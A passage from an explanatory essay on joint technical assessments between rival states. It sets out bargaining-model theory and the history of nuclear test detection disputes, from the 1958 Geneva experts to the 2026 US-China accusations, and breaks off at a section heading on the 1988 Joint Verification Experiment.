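# Joint technical assessments that reshaped rival states' strategic expectations

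## How disagreement about the future blocks agreements between rivals

A joint technical assessment is a study, measurement or review of a technical question that experts from rival states produce together, or whose results both sides accept. In 1958, Western and Soviet scientists met to work out whether instruments could detect nuclear tests. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites. During the 1980s, researchers in both blocs studied nuclear winter, the severe cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for governments since 1988, and international assessments of artificial intelligence began in 2023.

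Joint technical assessments can matter beyond the technical questions they answer. A government choosing between an agreement and a contest relies on its strategic expectations, meaning its beliefs about how a conflict or race would end, what it would cost, and whether the rival would keep an agreement. If experts change those beliefs on both sides, they may make possible a deal that neither government would have signed before. Whether this has ever happened is a historical question, separate from the theory of why it could happen, which comes mostly from the study of war.

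### The bargaining range

War harms both sides, so two states that could foresee its result should prefer to agree to that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon turned this puzzle into what is now the standard model. Two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, such as territory. A settlement gives A a share x and B the rest. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and each side suffers damage, cA for A and cB for B.

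Fighting is then worth p − cA to A, so A will accept any share larger than that. For B it is worth 1 − p − cB, so B will accept any settlement that leaves A with less than p + cB. Everything between those two limits is the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to conflict. With even odds and costs of 0.1 each, it runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Its width is simply the two costs added together. Military strength slides the range up or down without closing it, which is why an essay from the Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) in 2025 can hold that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is. (Fearon assumes that the states can divide the prize finely and that they do not enjoy gambling for its own sake. Neither assumption is very demanding.)

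So far, both sides have used the same p. If A instead puts its own chance of winning at pA, while B puts A's chance at pB, A will accept no less than pA − cA and B will concede no more than pB + cB. A settlement then exists only if the gap pA − pB is no larger than the combined costs of war, cA + cB. Optimism on both sides widens that gap and so shrinks the range of settlements both would accept.

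Suppose fighting would cost A and B each 0.1 of the value of what they dispute. A puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while B puts A's chance at 0.4. The gap of 0.3 exceeds their combined costs of 0.2, so no deal is acceptable to both. A deal would become possible if the gap shrank to 0.2 or the combined costs rose to 0.3.

| | A's chance, as A sees it | A's chance, as B sees it | Cost to each | Least A will take | Most B will concede | Deal? |
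|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | No |
| Estimates move closer | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Costs rise, estimates stay put | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Yes |

In the last row, the rivals disagree as sharply as before about who would win, but they can settle because each now expects fighting to do more damage.

Suppose that only A comes to believe in the higher cost in that row. A will then settle for 0.5, but B will still concede no more than 0.5, so the only possible deal is the one B likes best. In this model, a state that admits war would cost it more also admits it will accept less. A government may therefore have good reason to publicly dismiss a finding its own analysts accept, so its public dismissals are poor evidence of what it believes.

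The same logic applies outside war. Fearon notes that early economic studies of litigation explained costly trials by the parties' conflicting forecasts of the verdict. In the model, an arms race or a refused treaty can take the place of war as the result of failed talks. The fit is looser, since an arms race need not end with one side taking everything, but each government makes a similar comparison.

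### Keeping the agreement

A settlement that both sides prefer to conflict is still worthless if one of them expects the other to cheat. Suppose that secretly violating a treaty gains the violator 2 if nobody notices and loses it 3 if somebody does, while compliance counts as 0. If the chance of detection is d, the expected gain from cheating is 2(1 − d) − 3d, or 2 − 5d. Cheating is therefore no better than complying once d reaches 0.4. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so a more tempting violation needs better detection to deter it.

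Better instruments therefore matter when they raise the chance of detection past the threshold. An increase from 0.1 to 0.3 still leaves a state tempted to cheat, and an increase from 0.6 to 0.9 makes no difference if the state was already deterred. The two sides may also disagree about the chance of detection. If a would-be violator thinks it would be caught with probability 0.6, it will comply. But if the other side puts that probability at only 0.3, it will expect cheating and refuse to sign, and the two will lose a treaty that would have held. An assessment can help here without any new instruments, by correcting the side that underestimates its ability to detect cheating.

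A joint assessment can change three of a state's estimates: the outcome of a contest, its cost, and the likelihood that cheating will be detected. Changing the first can also do harm. Fearon shows that states that agree on every number can still go to war if power is about to shift and the rising state cannot bind itself to be moderate later. Suppose A is rising relative to B, and they dispute a prize that yields 1 each year. Both value next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's, so owning the prize forever is worth 10. B would win a war this year with probability 0.6, but in any later year with probability only 0.3, and war costs it 1. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to B. If B waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole prize, worth 1. From next year, A will offer only enough to keep a weakened B from fighting, which is 0.2 a year, worth 1.8 now. Peace is worth at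 most 2.8 to B, so B attacks.

Nobody in this example is misinformed, so a joint forecast could create the problem rather than solve it if it convinced both governments that one of them would soon pull far ahead. Fearon's solution is for the rising state to limit or hand over the sources of its new strength. A promise to do that must be verified, which again depends on detection.

### Private information and shared uncertainty

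The usual explanation for why two governments hold different estimates is that one has private information, something relevant that the other does not know. In Fearon's account, the Japanese chief of staff told an imperial council in February 1904 that Japan had an even chance against Russia if it attacked at once. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew far more than any Russian did about how its own reformed army would fight. The Russians made no real concessions, and Japan went to war.

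Japan could not simply have told the Russians what it knew, because they had no reason to believe a rival's boasts and explaining the plan of attack would have spoiled it. Fearon proves a general version of the credibility problem. If a state loses nothing by making an announcement, it will make whichever one wins it the best terms, so the listener learns nothing from it. A measurement that the listener's own experts have taken or checked avoids this problem, which is perhaps the best theoretical argument for joint assessment between rivals. But a measurement good enough to convince the other side may still reveal what the state being measured most wants to hide.

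Shared uncertainty is different because neither side knows the relevant fact, however openly they talk. In this model, it does not by itself make conflict more likely. Suppose A's chance of winning is either 0.8 or 0.2, depending on whether an untried weapon works, and both states think the two cases equally likely. Each uses the average, 0.5, and with costs of 0.1 for each side, the range of acceptable agreements runs from 0.4 to 0.6, as it would if they knew the odds were even. If they then test the weapon together, the range moves to either 0.7 to 0.9 or 0.1 to 0.3. Its width stays the same, but the result determines which state gets the better bargain, so a state that expects to lose by the test may prefer not to know.

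Rivals can read the same evidence so differently that no agreement is acceptable to both. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models two nations that bargain while they fight. *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (Smith and Stam, 2006) explains that the nations start with different priors (probabilities held before the evidence comes in) about which of them would win a war fought to the finish, and that this difference is one of the basic causes of war in the model. Smith and Stam give the example of two countries that watch a new weapon being used in someone else's war. Both see the same battles but can still disagree about what the weapon would do in a war between them.

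Many theorists dislike this explanation because of a short proof by the mathematician Robert Aumann. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann 1976) shows that if two people have the same priors and their updated estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal, even if they rest on quite different information. Common knowledge means that each person knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Aumann gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, about which two people start out equally ignorant. One sees a single toss land heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3. The other sees a single toss land tails and puts it at 1/3. If each knows that the other has seen just one toss, they can work out both results when they share their estimates, and they both move to 1/2.

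The two people learn less from each other's estimates when neither knows how many tosses the other has seen. An estimate of 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. Aumann's result implies that their estimates will become equal if they keep revising and announcing them, but they would agree immediately if they compared their tosses. Rival governments therefore have a reason to exchange data as well as conclusions. The proof also assumes that the two people trust each other's stated estimates, which rivals seldom do.

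Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay's *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) applies the argument to war. It opens with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die in private and may then agree to bet, for a small fee, on who has the higher number. Looking only at her own die, Alice would bet on a 4, 5 or 6. But Bob reasons the same way, so if he agrees to bet he has at least a 4, and Alice can do no better than tie with a 4. Neither player should therefore bet on a 4. The same reasoning then rules out betting on a 5, and two players with 6s would tie and pay the fee for nothing, so neither ever bets. A rival's willingness to fight is likewise evidence that its private information is favorable, and Fey and Ramsay prove that the same result holds for war if the two states share a prior, either can always choose a settlement instead, and both recognize a war when it comes.

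Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), reply that the argument depends entirely on the middle condition, which lets a state impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. In their model, one state makes a single offer, which the other can refuse by going to war. Suppose the opponent's chance of winning is 0.7 if it is strong and 0.4 if it is weak, and war costs each side 0.1. An offer of 0.6 satisfies both types, while an offer of 0.3 satisfies only the weak one. By their formula, the first state does best to offer 0.3 as long as it puts the chance of facing a strong opponent at 0.6 or less. If the opponent turns out to be strong, war follows, even though both states share a prior and behave rationally. Their objection seems right, since real states cannot force a determined enemy to accept a settlement. In this example, a trusted measurement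 that raised the first state's estimate above 0.6 would lead it to make the larger offer.

Fey and Ramsay (2005) argue in *The Common Priors Assumption* that explaining wars by differing priors is close to saying that nations fight because they like to, and that what looks like a difference in outlook is usually a difference in background information. They have a point, but a single shared finding can still push rivals apart. In one of their examples, two countries share a prior and both put country A's chance of winning at 1/3. Both then learn the same new fact, which rules out a possibility that only one of them still considered open. That country's estimate rises to 1/2, while the other's stays at 1/3.

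It still seems hard to describe governments without assuming that they hold different prior beliefs. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions continue to disagree heartily about probabilities, and that each may suspect the other of bias. He concluded that reconciling two estimates makes sense if the parties are in effect exchanging information, but not if their differences are innate.

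Even then, more evidence can help if there is enough of it. Suppose the earlier rivals, at 0.7 and 0.4, each hold their opinion about as firmly as if they had watched ten trials. They now watch ten real trials together, which split evenly. A's estimate falls to 0.6 and B's rises to 0.45. The gap has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.15, which is less than their combined costs of 0.2, so a deal is possible even though they still disagree. Joint work is therefore better suited to questions that can be measured repeatedly than to those answered only once, when it is too late to bargain. It is harder still for reflexive forecasts, whose publication changes what they forecast.

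### Which experts governments believe

The bargaining model treats a state as a single decision-maker that takes in evidence, but real governments learn about seismic waves or soot from specialists, and they choose which specialists to hear. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) gave the best-known account of this process in the *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization*. He used the name "epistemic communities" for networks of experts who share beliefs about causes and values, tests of valid knowledge, and a policy aim. When a problem is complex and leaders are unsure, these networks explain causes and effects, help states identify their own interests, propose policies and pick out points on which negotiators might settle. They can change what a government thinks it is bargaining about, as well as the probabilities it assigns to outcomes.

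Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, applied the idea to rivals, arguing that an American community of strategists and scientists played a key part in creating the understanding of nuclear arms control that the superpowers came to share. In Adler's account, the experts were several factions with some common ground, so a network can have influence without full agreement among its members. Their ideas had to prevail over intellectual and political opponents at home before they could spread abroad. Agreement between scientists from two countries may therefore not be enough to bring their governments to agreement.

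This whole body of work may overstate the influence of experts. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most of the research looks narrowly at groups of scientists and uses single case studies. Researchers who pick a case because experts were prominent in it will tend to find that experts mattered.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), by Cash, Clark and colleagues, examines why governments use some assessments and ignore others. It argues that an effective assessment must be salient, credible and legitimate at once, in the eyes of several audiences. An assessment is salient if it bears on a decision the user faces and arrives in time to affect it. It is credible if the user believes the evidence and the people behind it, and legitimate if the user thinks the process was fair to its interests and point of view. An assessment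 needs a minimum of each quality, so more of one may not make up for too little of another, and efforts to raise one can lower the others.

Rivalry makes those trade-offs harder. When one government trusts a laboratory because it works closely with the military, the other distrusts it for the same reason. Including both sides makes the process more legitimate, but it may produce a text too general to inform any decision. In the earlier model, an assessment that only one government finds credible changes only that government's estimate. That can be enough for a deal if the more optimistic side revises its estimate, but it can also leave the side that revised with the worse bargain.

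### How to tell whether an assessment changed expectations

Evidence of whether an assessment worked has to concern the rivals' beliefs, because whether they later reached an agreement does not settle the question. Their estimates can move much closer together and still differ by more than the costs of failing to agree. Evidence about their beliefs can be found in four places.

Timing is the easiest to check. A finding cannot explain a decision that officials made before they learned of it, though they often learn of findings in briefings well before publication.

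Internal documents are the best evidence, because governments have less incentive to distort what they say in private. Fearon's account of July 1914 shows their value. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, in a cable to the embassy in London, the German secretary of state had already dismissed what was coming from St Petersburg as "some blustering". Someone who saw only the public exchange might think Germany had taken the warning seriously. For an assessment, the equivalent would be an intelligence estimate, cabinet minute or set of negotiating instructions that cites the finding and revises a judgement because of it. Memoirs and interviews are weaker evidence, especially those of the scientists who took part.

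A changed position is stronger evidence that a joint assessment influenced a government if the change was difficult to make and matches the assessment's finding. Admitting foreign inspectors, giving up a number that a delegation has defended for years, or rewriting a war plan is much harder than praising a report. If experts report that they can detect explosions above a certain size, a new proposal built around that size suggests that the finding had an effect, while a general warming of relations is very weak evidence.

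A new leader, a shrinking budget, protests at home or a country's own secret intelligence could also produce the same change at the same time. A government may also use an assessment as cover for a decision it has already made. In that case the assessment is useful but hasn't changed the government's expectations. One test is whether the same government moved just as far on matters where it had no such assessment. If it did, the assessment probably explains little. The archives needed to settle the point often stay closed for decades, and some governments never open them, so judgments about recent cases rest mostly on timing and public positions.

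## Detecting nuclear tests: the 1958 experts' agreement and the dispute over Soviet yields

By 1958 American and Soviet leaders had both said they would discuss a ban on nuclear tests. The Americans wanted a working system for detecting violations before any ban took effect, while the Soviets wanted the ban first and suspected that inspectors would spy. In April President Eisenhower proposed that scientists from both sides study detection, calling such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (a comprehensive test ban treaty), explain that the Soviets took this to mean the talks were a formality before a treaty, while the Americans meant to find out whether a treaty was possible.

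### The agreement of August 1958

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Scientists came from four Western and four Eastern countries, though Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later released, called it in effect a conference between the USSR and the West. The experts had little trouble with explosions in the air or the sea, which can be detected by their sound waves and, in the air, by radio signals and radioactive debris. A deeply buried explosion releases no debris, so only its seismic waves reveal it, and thousands of earthquakes a year produce similar waves. The experts also had almost no data on such explosions, because the world's only contained underground nuclear explosion had been Rainier, a Nevada test of September 1957 with a yield (the energy released) of 1.7 kilotons, or 1,700 tons of TNT.

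The experts accepted one way of telling a test from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground should first move up at every distant station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slip past each other, and the ground first moves down at some stations. A clear downward first movement would therefore identify an earthquake. But that movement is small and easily lost in background noise, so the method needs many good stations. Western delegates refused to rely on stations run only by Soviet staff, because switching a few wires would record an upward movement as a downward one and make a test look like an earthquake.

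The number of stations depended on how small an explosion the system had to identify. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Both sides accepted a system based on Penney's plan and reported that "a workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would still look like five-kiloton tests. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, that meant two to eight suspicious events a month.

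The experts did not agree on who would decide whether to inspect unidentified events. The West wanted every such event inspected, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member.

On 22 August, the day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed treaty negotiations and offered to stop testing for a year once they began. The timing suggests that the experts' report mattered, as does his willingness to make the offer against the wishes of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission. But the United States was also under pressure to respond to the Soviet halt in testing announced in March. The report's effect on Soviet policy is harder to see, since Moscow had already accepted monitoring posts on its territory in principle in 1957.

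### Why the agreement came apart

In October 1958 the United States carried out Hardtack II, a test series that included several underground explosions. The new records led American seismologists to conclude that readings from their best stations had overstated the magnitude of Rainier, and they cut it from 4.25 to 4.06. Magnitude measures the size of a seismic event on a logarithmic scale, where one extra unit means waves ten times larger. Even a small cut matters a great deal because weak earthquakes vastly outnumber strong ones, so a five-kiloton test that produces a weaker signal than expected must be distinguished from many more earthquakes.

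In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva system would reach 90% identification at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, testified soon afterwards that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year might be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

Some internal evidence suggests that American officials believed this. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records James Fisk, who had led the US scientists in Geneva, telling officials that the new data were considerably more reliable than the Rainier data behind the experts' report. It also includes an argument that, if the talks collapsed, a break over controls would look better to the public than one over wider disarmament, so the finding was also convenient, at least for anyone who expected the talks to fail.

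Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. They relented in November 1959 and sent scientists to a second technical meeting, where the delegations first argued over whether they could reopen the 1958 conclusions. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* uses the verbatim records to show how the two teams fitted different lines to data from the same few explosions. In the table, M is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons.

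| | American scientists | Soviet scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted relation | M = 3.65 + log Y | M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y |
| Magnitude of a 1-kiloton test | 3.65 | 4.2 |
| Magnitude of a 10-kiloton test | 4.65 | 4.87 |
| Earthquakes a year larger than a 1-kiloton test | 25,000 | 7,400, later 3,000 |

The 1958 experts had put the last figure at 10,000. The two lines meet at about 45 kilotons and separate as explosions get smaller, so the teams disagreed most about the tests that were easiest to hide.

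Much of the gap came from which stations each side counted. Between roughly 1,000 and 2,000 kilometers from an explosion, a layer in the upper mantle spreads the seismic waves out and leaves a "shadow zone" of weak signals. The Soviets left out stations in that zone, while the Americans kept every reading and accused the Soviets of discarding data they disliked. For the test called Blanca, the Soviets calculated an average magnitude of 5.1 and the Americans 4.8. Both ways of choosing stations were defensible, but the Soviet complaint that the Americans had used the wrong seismographs was weaker, since Fisk replied that no existing instrument met the 1958 specification.

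Barth found that every scientist's technical position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether a test ban was a good idea. The records contain no evidence that the Soviet scientists privately doubted their own arguments, and no instruction to the Americans to stress disagreement. This looks like the case from the previous section, in which rivals see the same events but still disagree because they started with different beliefs.

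Neither team had the relation between yield and magnitude right. The formula that seismologists had adopted for Nevada by 1981 gives a one-kiloton test a magnitude of 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two teams' figures. But the Americans were far too pessimistic about telling earthquakes from tests. Romney's estimate implied that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the USSR and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton test, and by the early 1970s the accepted number was about zero. The improvement came mainly from comparing waves along the Earth's surface with waves through its interior, a method that played no part in the Geneva talks. When the interior waves are equal, an earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times stronger than an explosion's, so the comparison separates most earthquakes from tests.

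### The big hole

The second technical meeting also addressed decoupling, or muffling a test by setting it off in a large cavity. An ordinary underground explosion crushes and permanently deforms the rock around it. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure on its walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and the seismic waves are much weaker. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated that decoupling could shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300. By the American formula above, a 300-kiloton bomb would then look like a one-kiloton bomb.

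A US government panel thought a tenfold reduction in apparent yield more likely, and experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 generally supported the "big hole" theory but found a reduction of less than 300-fold. Latter opposed a test ban, but the physicist Hans Bethe, who favored one, defended the theory beside him in Geneva, so the theory was more than a way to wreck the talks. Bethe later recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole". They asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend its time inventing ways around one. Barth writes that they dismissed the idea as speculation, but Richards and Zavales report that after several meetings the Russians accepted the theory and denied only that anyone had shown it would work.

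The theory of decoupling led the Americans to lower their estimate of the chance of catching a violation, although there was very little evidence for it. Nobody had muffled a nuclear explosion this way. When the United States began preparing an experiment with a shot of only 100 tons, it expected the cavity to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun to dig.

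### The treaty of 1963

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons in Nevada. The Soviets accepted this threshold in March, provided that both sides also refrained from smaller tests for the time being. Seismology's clearest effect on either side's diplomacy was that both governments had now built a proposal around a measured limit.

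The two governments still disagreed about inspections. Washington asked for 20 a year on Soviet territory and Moscow offered three. American research then cut the estimated number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40. By early 1963 President Kennedy was asking for eight to ten inspections, while Khrushchev offered two or three. The United States had lowered its request in response to the evidence, but Soviet negotiators had always said that the number was a political matter, so better seismology gave them no particular reason to raise their offer.

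The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It contained no verification arrangements because each side could monitor compliance with its own instruments. Richards and Zavales conclude that the perceived weakness of seismology strongly helped to prevent a complete ban. That seems right, but Kennedy would also have lacked the Senate votes for a complete ban even if the two sides had agreed on a number of inspections. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

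### How a seismogram becomes a yield

The next dispute was about size. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, so each side now had to estimate how large the other's explosions were. The usual measure was body-wave magnitude, written mb, which seismologists calculate from waves that travel through the Earth's interior. They take the height of the first few seconds of the wave, divide it by the time the wave takes to complete one cycle, take the logarithm, and add a correction for distance. Yield then follows from

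mb = a + b log Y,

where the logarithm is to base 10 and the constants a and b come from explosions of known yield. American analysts had such explosions mainly in Nevada. The later formulas that Richards and Zavales cite are 3.92 + 0.81 log Y for Nevada and 4.45 + 0.75 log Y for the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. By these formulas a 150-kiloton explosion measures about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 at Semipalatinsk.

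The cause is the difference in the rock far below the two test sites. Nevada sits in a geologically young region where the upper mantle is unusually hot and perhaps partly molten, and hot rock absorbs much of the energy of waves passing through it. The rock beneath Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid, so waves lose less energy there. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, describes a way to check this using surface waves, which mostly bypass the hot zone. When seismologists compared explosions whose surface waves were equally strong, the body waves from Nevada were 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units weaker.

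For a simple example, suppose both sites have a slope of 0.75, with a constant of 4.10 in Nevada and 4.45 at Semipalatinsk, an offset of 0.35. A station records a Soviet test at magnitude 6.05. Its yield depends on how much of the offset the analyst allows for:

| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Inferred yield | Within the 150-kiloton limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 398 kilotons | No |
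| 0.10 | 293 kilotons | No |
| 0.20 | 215 kilotons | No |
| 0.30 | 158 kilotons | Barely over |
| 0.35 | 136 kilotons | Yes |

The full correction divides the yield by 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. The same seismogram can therefore indicate either a test that complies with the treaty or a gross violation, depending on the temperature of the rock under a different continent.

An early clue came in March 1960, when the Soviets exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia, in Soviet Central Asia, and reported that it shook the ground as much as five kilotons would have under Rainier's conditions. Today's seismologists would expect roughly that result. Latter refused to accept it because the Soviets had supplied no confirming details, as Fearon's account of rivals' announcements would predict. Another clue came the next year, when a three-kiloton American test in New Mexico produced larger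 signals than a five-kiloton one in Nevada. If both sides had signed a ban on tests above magnitude 4.75 in 1960, it would have allowed tests of about ten kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at Semipalatinsk.

### The accusations of cheating

In March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that several Soviet tests constituted "a likely violation" of obligations under the 1974 treaty. The Senate had never consented to ratify the treaty, but both governments had said they would respect its limit. Critics thought the charge rested largely on too small a correction for geological differences between the US and Soviet test sites. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) wrote that failure to account for these differences had led to overestimates and to incorrect claims of cheating. Jack Evernden was a senior seismologist at the US Geological Survey, so the dissent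 came from inside the government as well as from universities.

The most telling dissent came from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In February 1987 Milo Nordyke, who led its verification program, told senators that the pattern of Soviet tests was consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. Livermore had no obvious reason to favor the Soviets, since it designed nuclear weapons and its director had urged the Senate to reject the 1963 treaty.

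Lynn Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, and colleagues calculated that the six largest tests in East Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986 averaged about 150 kilotons. They used a correction of 0.35, chosen to make the body waves agree with the surface waves. The Office of Technology Assessment came to the same view. With a smaller correction, about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 seemed to exceed 150 kilotons, but the same method made about as many American tests look illegal. Any country that tests right up to a limit will produce some readings above it because of measurement error.

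The accusers also argued that the Soviets had first obeyed the treaty's limit and then abandoned it, because the largest explosions at Semipalatinsk became markedly bigger about two years after the signing. But the site had shown a similar pattern in the two years before the treaty, and the Soviets may have moved their larger tests there from the Arctic. In 1987 the Soviets also offered to let Americans measure explosions at Semipalatinsk. A better calibration would apply to old seismograms as well as new ones, so if the Soviets had been cheating, the measurements would have helped the Americans prove it.

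Both sides of the American argument also used statistics about error. Officials described seismic estimates as accurate to a factor of two, which means that the true yield should lie between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this understated what seismology could do:

| Method | Factor of uncertainty | 95% range around an estimate of 150 kilotons |
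|---|---|---|
| Official description of current practice | 2 | 75 to 300 |
| Body waves combined with other seismic waves | about 1.5 | 100 to 225 |
| The same, after calibrating the Soviet site | 1.3 | 115 to 195 |

A Defense Department official told the Senate that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. The Office of Technology Assessment answered that even with a factor-of-two uncertainty, the chance of measuring a 300-kiloton test at 150 kilotons or less was under one in 40. The chance of measuring two such tests that low was about one in 1,600, and for three it was about one in 64,000.

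The first figure is sound, but the other two are too reassuring. They hold only if the errors in different tests are independent, and the office itself attributed most of the uncertainty near 150 kilotons to not having calibrated the site. An error in the geological correction would skew the estimate for every test in the same direction, so repeated testing would never expose it. Independently measuring the yields of a few explosions would remove most of that problem.

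Better measurement could not settle how accurate yield estimates needed to be. When the two governments negotiated the treaty in 1974, American officials considered a factor of two adequate. By 1987 the administration wanted a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for CORRTEX, the on-site method it was promoting. Many people suspected that officials had chosen the standard to match CORRTEX. In terms of the earlier detection model, both the estimated chance of detecting a violation and the chance Washington required had risen.

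Americans measured a Soviet test on site in September 1988, as part of the Joint Verification Experiment. In *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, Sykes and Ekstrom used existing seismic curves to estimate the yield at 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site results. The comparison covered only one explosion, but it supported the corrections behind the findings of compliance.

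### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

A private American group put instruments near Semipalatinsk before either government measured the other's tests. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in July 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, arguing among other things that nobody could verify a moratorium. *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) recounts how Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, suggested in autumn 1985 that a non-governmental organization might verify it. After a workshop in Moscow in May 1986, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three stations, the first of which was running by July.

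The stations added less to the detection of tests than one might expect, because an array of seismometers in Norway had already picked up a quarter-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk from 3,800 kilometers away. The stations were more useful for telling small explosions from other events and for studying how waves travel through Soviet rock. The Soviets set off chemical explosions of known size for these studies, and a station 255 kilometers away clearly recorded one of only ten tons. Seismologists still disagreed about how far results from one area would apply to the whole Soviet Union.

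The stations mattered more politically. Many members of the Politburo disliked such one-sided openness, and Gorbachev asked Velikhov whether the work should go on. Velikhov recalls answering, "Sorry boss, they are already here!" Von Hippel believes that, because of the project, verification no longer seemed an insuperable obstacle to a complete ban. He took part in the project and is not a neutral witness, but a vote in Congress gives his view some support. In May 1987 the House of Representatives voted 234 to 187 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton, provided that the Soviets stopped too and that both countries accepted monitoring on their own soil, which the stations had shown to be possible.

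The administration did not change its policy, though, and the House had other reasons to act, including a large public campaign for a nuclear freeze. Soviet policy had changed before the measurements were made. Gorbachev let the seismologists in because he already wanted to end testing and needed to convince Americans that he meant it.

### Accusations against China

The present dispute concerns explosions far below 150 kilotons. *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a September 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that the Trump administration had been holding quiet talks with China about its growing arsenal, amid doubts about whether Beijing was observing a 30-year test ban. *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026) says the talks took place alongside meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, and that American officials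 asked China to answer accusations that it had secretly conducted very low-yield tests. American officials had already protested in Geneva in February.

Decoupled tests are hard to prove or disprove from a distance. In rock like that of East Kazakhstan, a one-kiloton explosion should have a seismic magnitude of about 4.45. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that full decoupling makes low-frequency waves about 70 times weaker, lowering the magnitude by 1.85 to 2.6. The global network that seismologists were designing in 1994 would have detected events down to about magnitude 3 to 3.5 in much of Eurasia. High-frequency waves are weakened only about seven to tenfold, which would leave a magnitude of roughly 3.5, but they fade with distance and the best readings come from nearby stations. Even if stations detected a signal of that size, it could have come from a small earthquake or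 a mine.

On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, explains that the blast imitated a decoupled test, the kind that China allegedly conducts. The United States is again working alone on the problem that Latter and Bethe raised in 1959, so China has no more reason to trust the results than the Soviets had to trust those from Hardtack II.

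Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* that by early October the administration was also pressing for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites. Visits that included calibration shots would help analysts interpret small signals from those sites, but they might do less to settle the existing accusations than calibration did in the 1980s. Everyone then agreed that the Soviet explosions were nuclear tests and argued only about their size, whereas Washington and Beijing would first have to agree that a nuclear test had taken place.

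## The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the precedent for calibration visits, each superpower measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Both governments wanted to verify compliance with the 150-kiloton limit of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty but disagreed about the method. The Soviet Union favored seismometers thousands of kilometers away, while the United States preferred CORRTEX, which estimates yield from how fast the underground shock wave crushes a cable buried beside the bomb.

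### How the rivals came to invite each other

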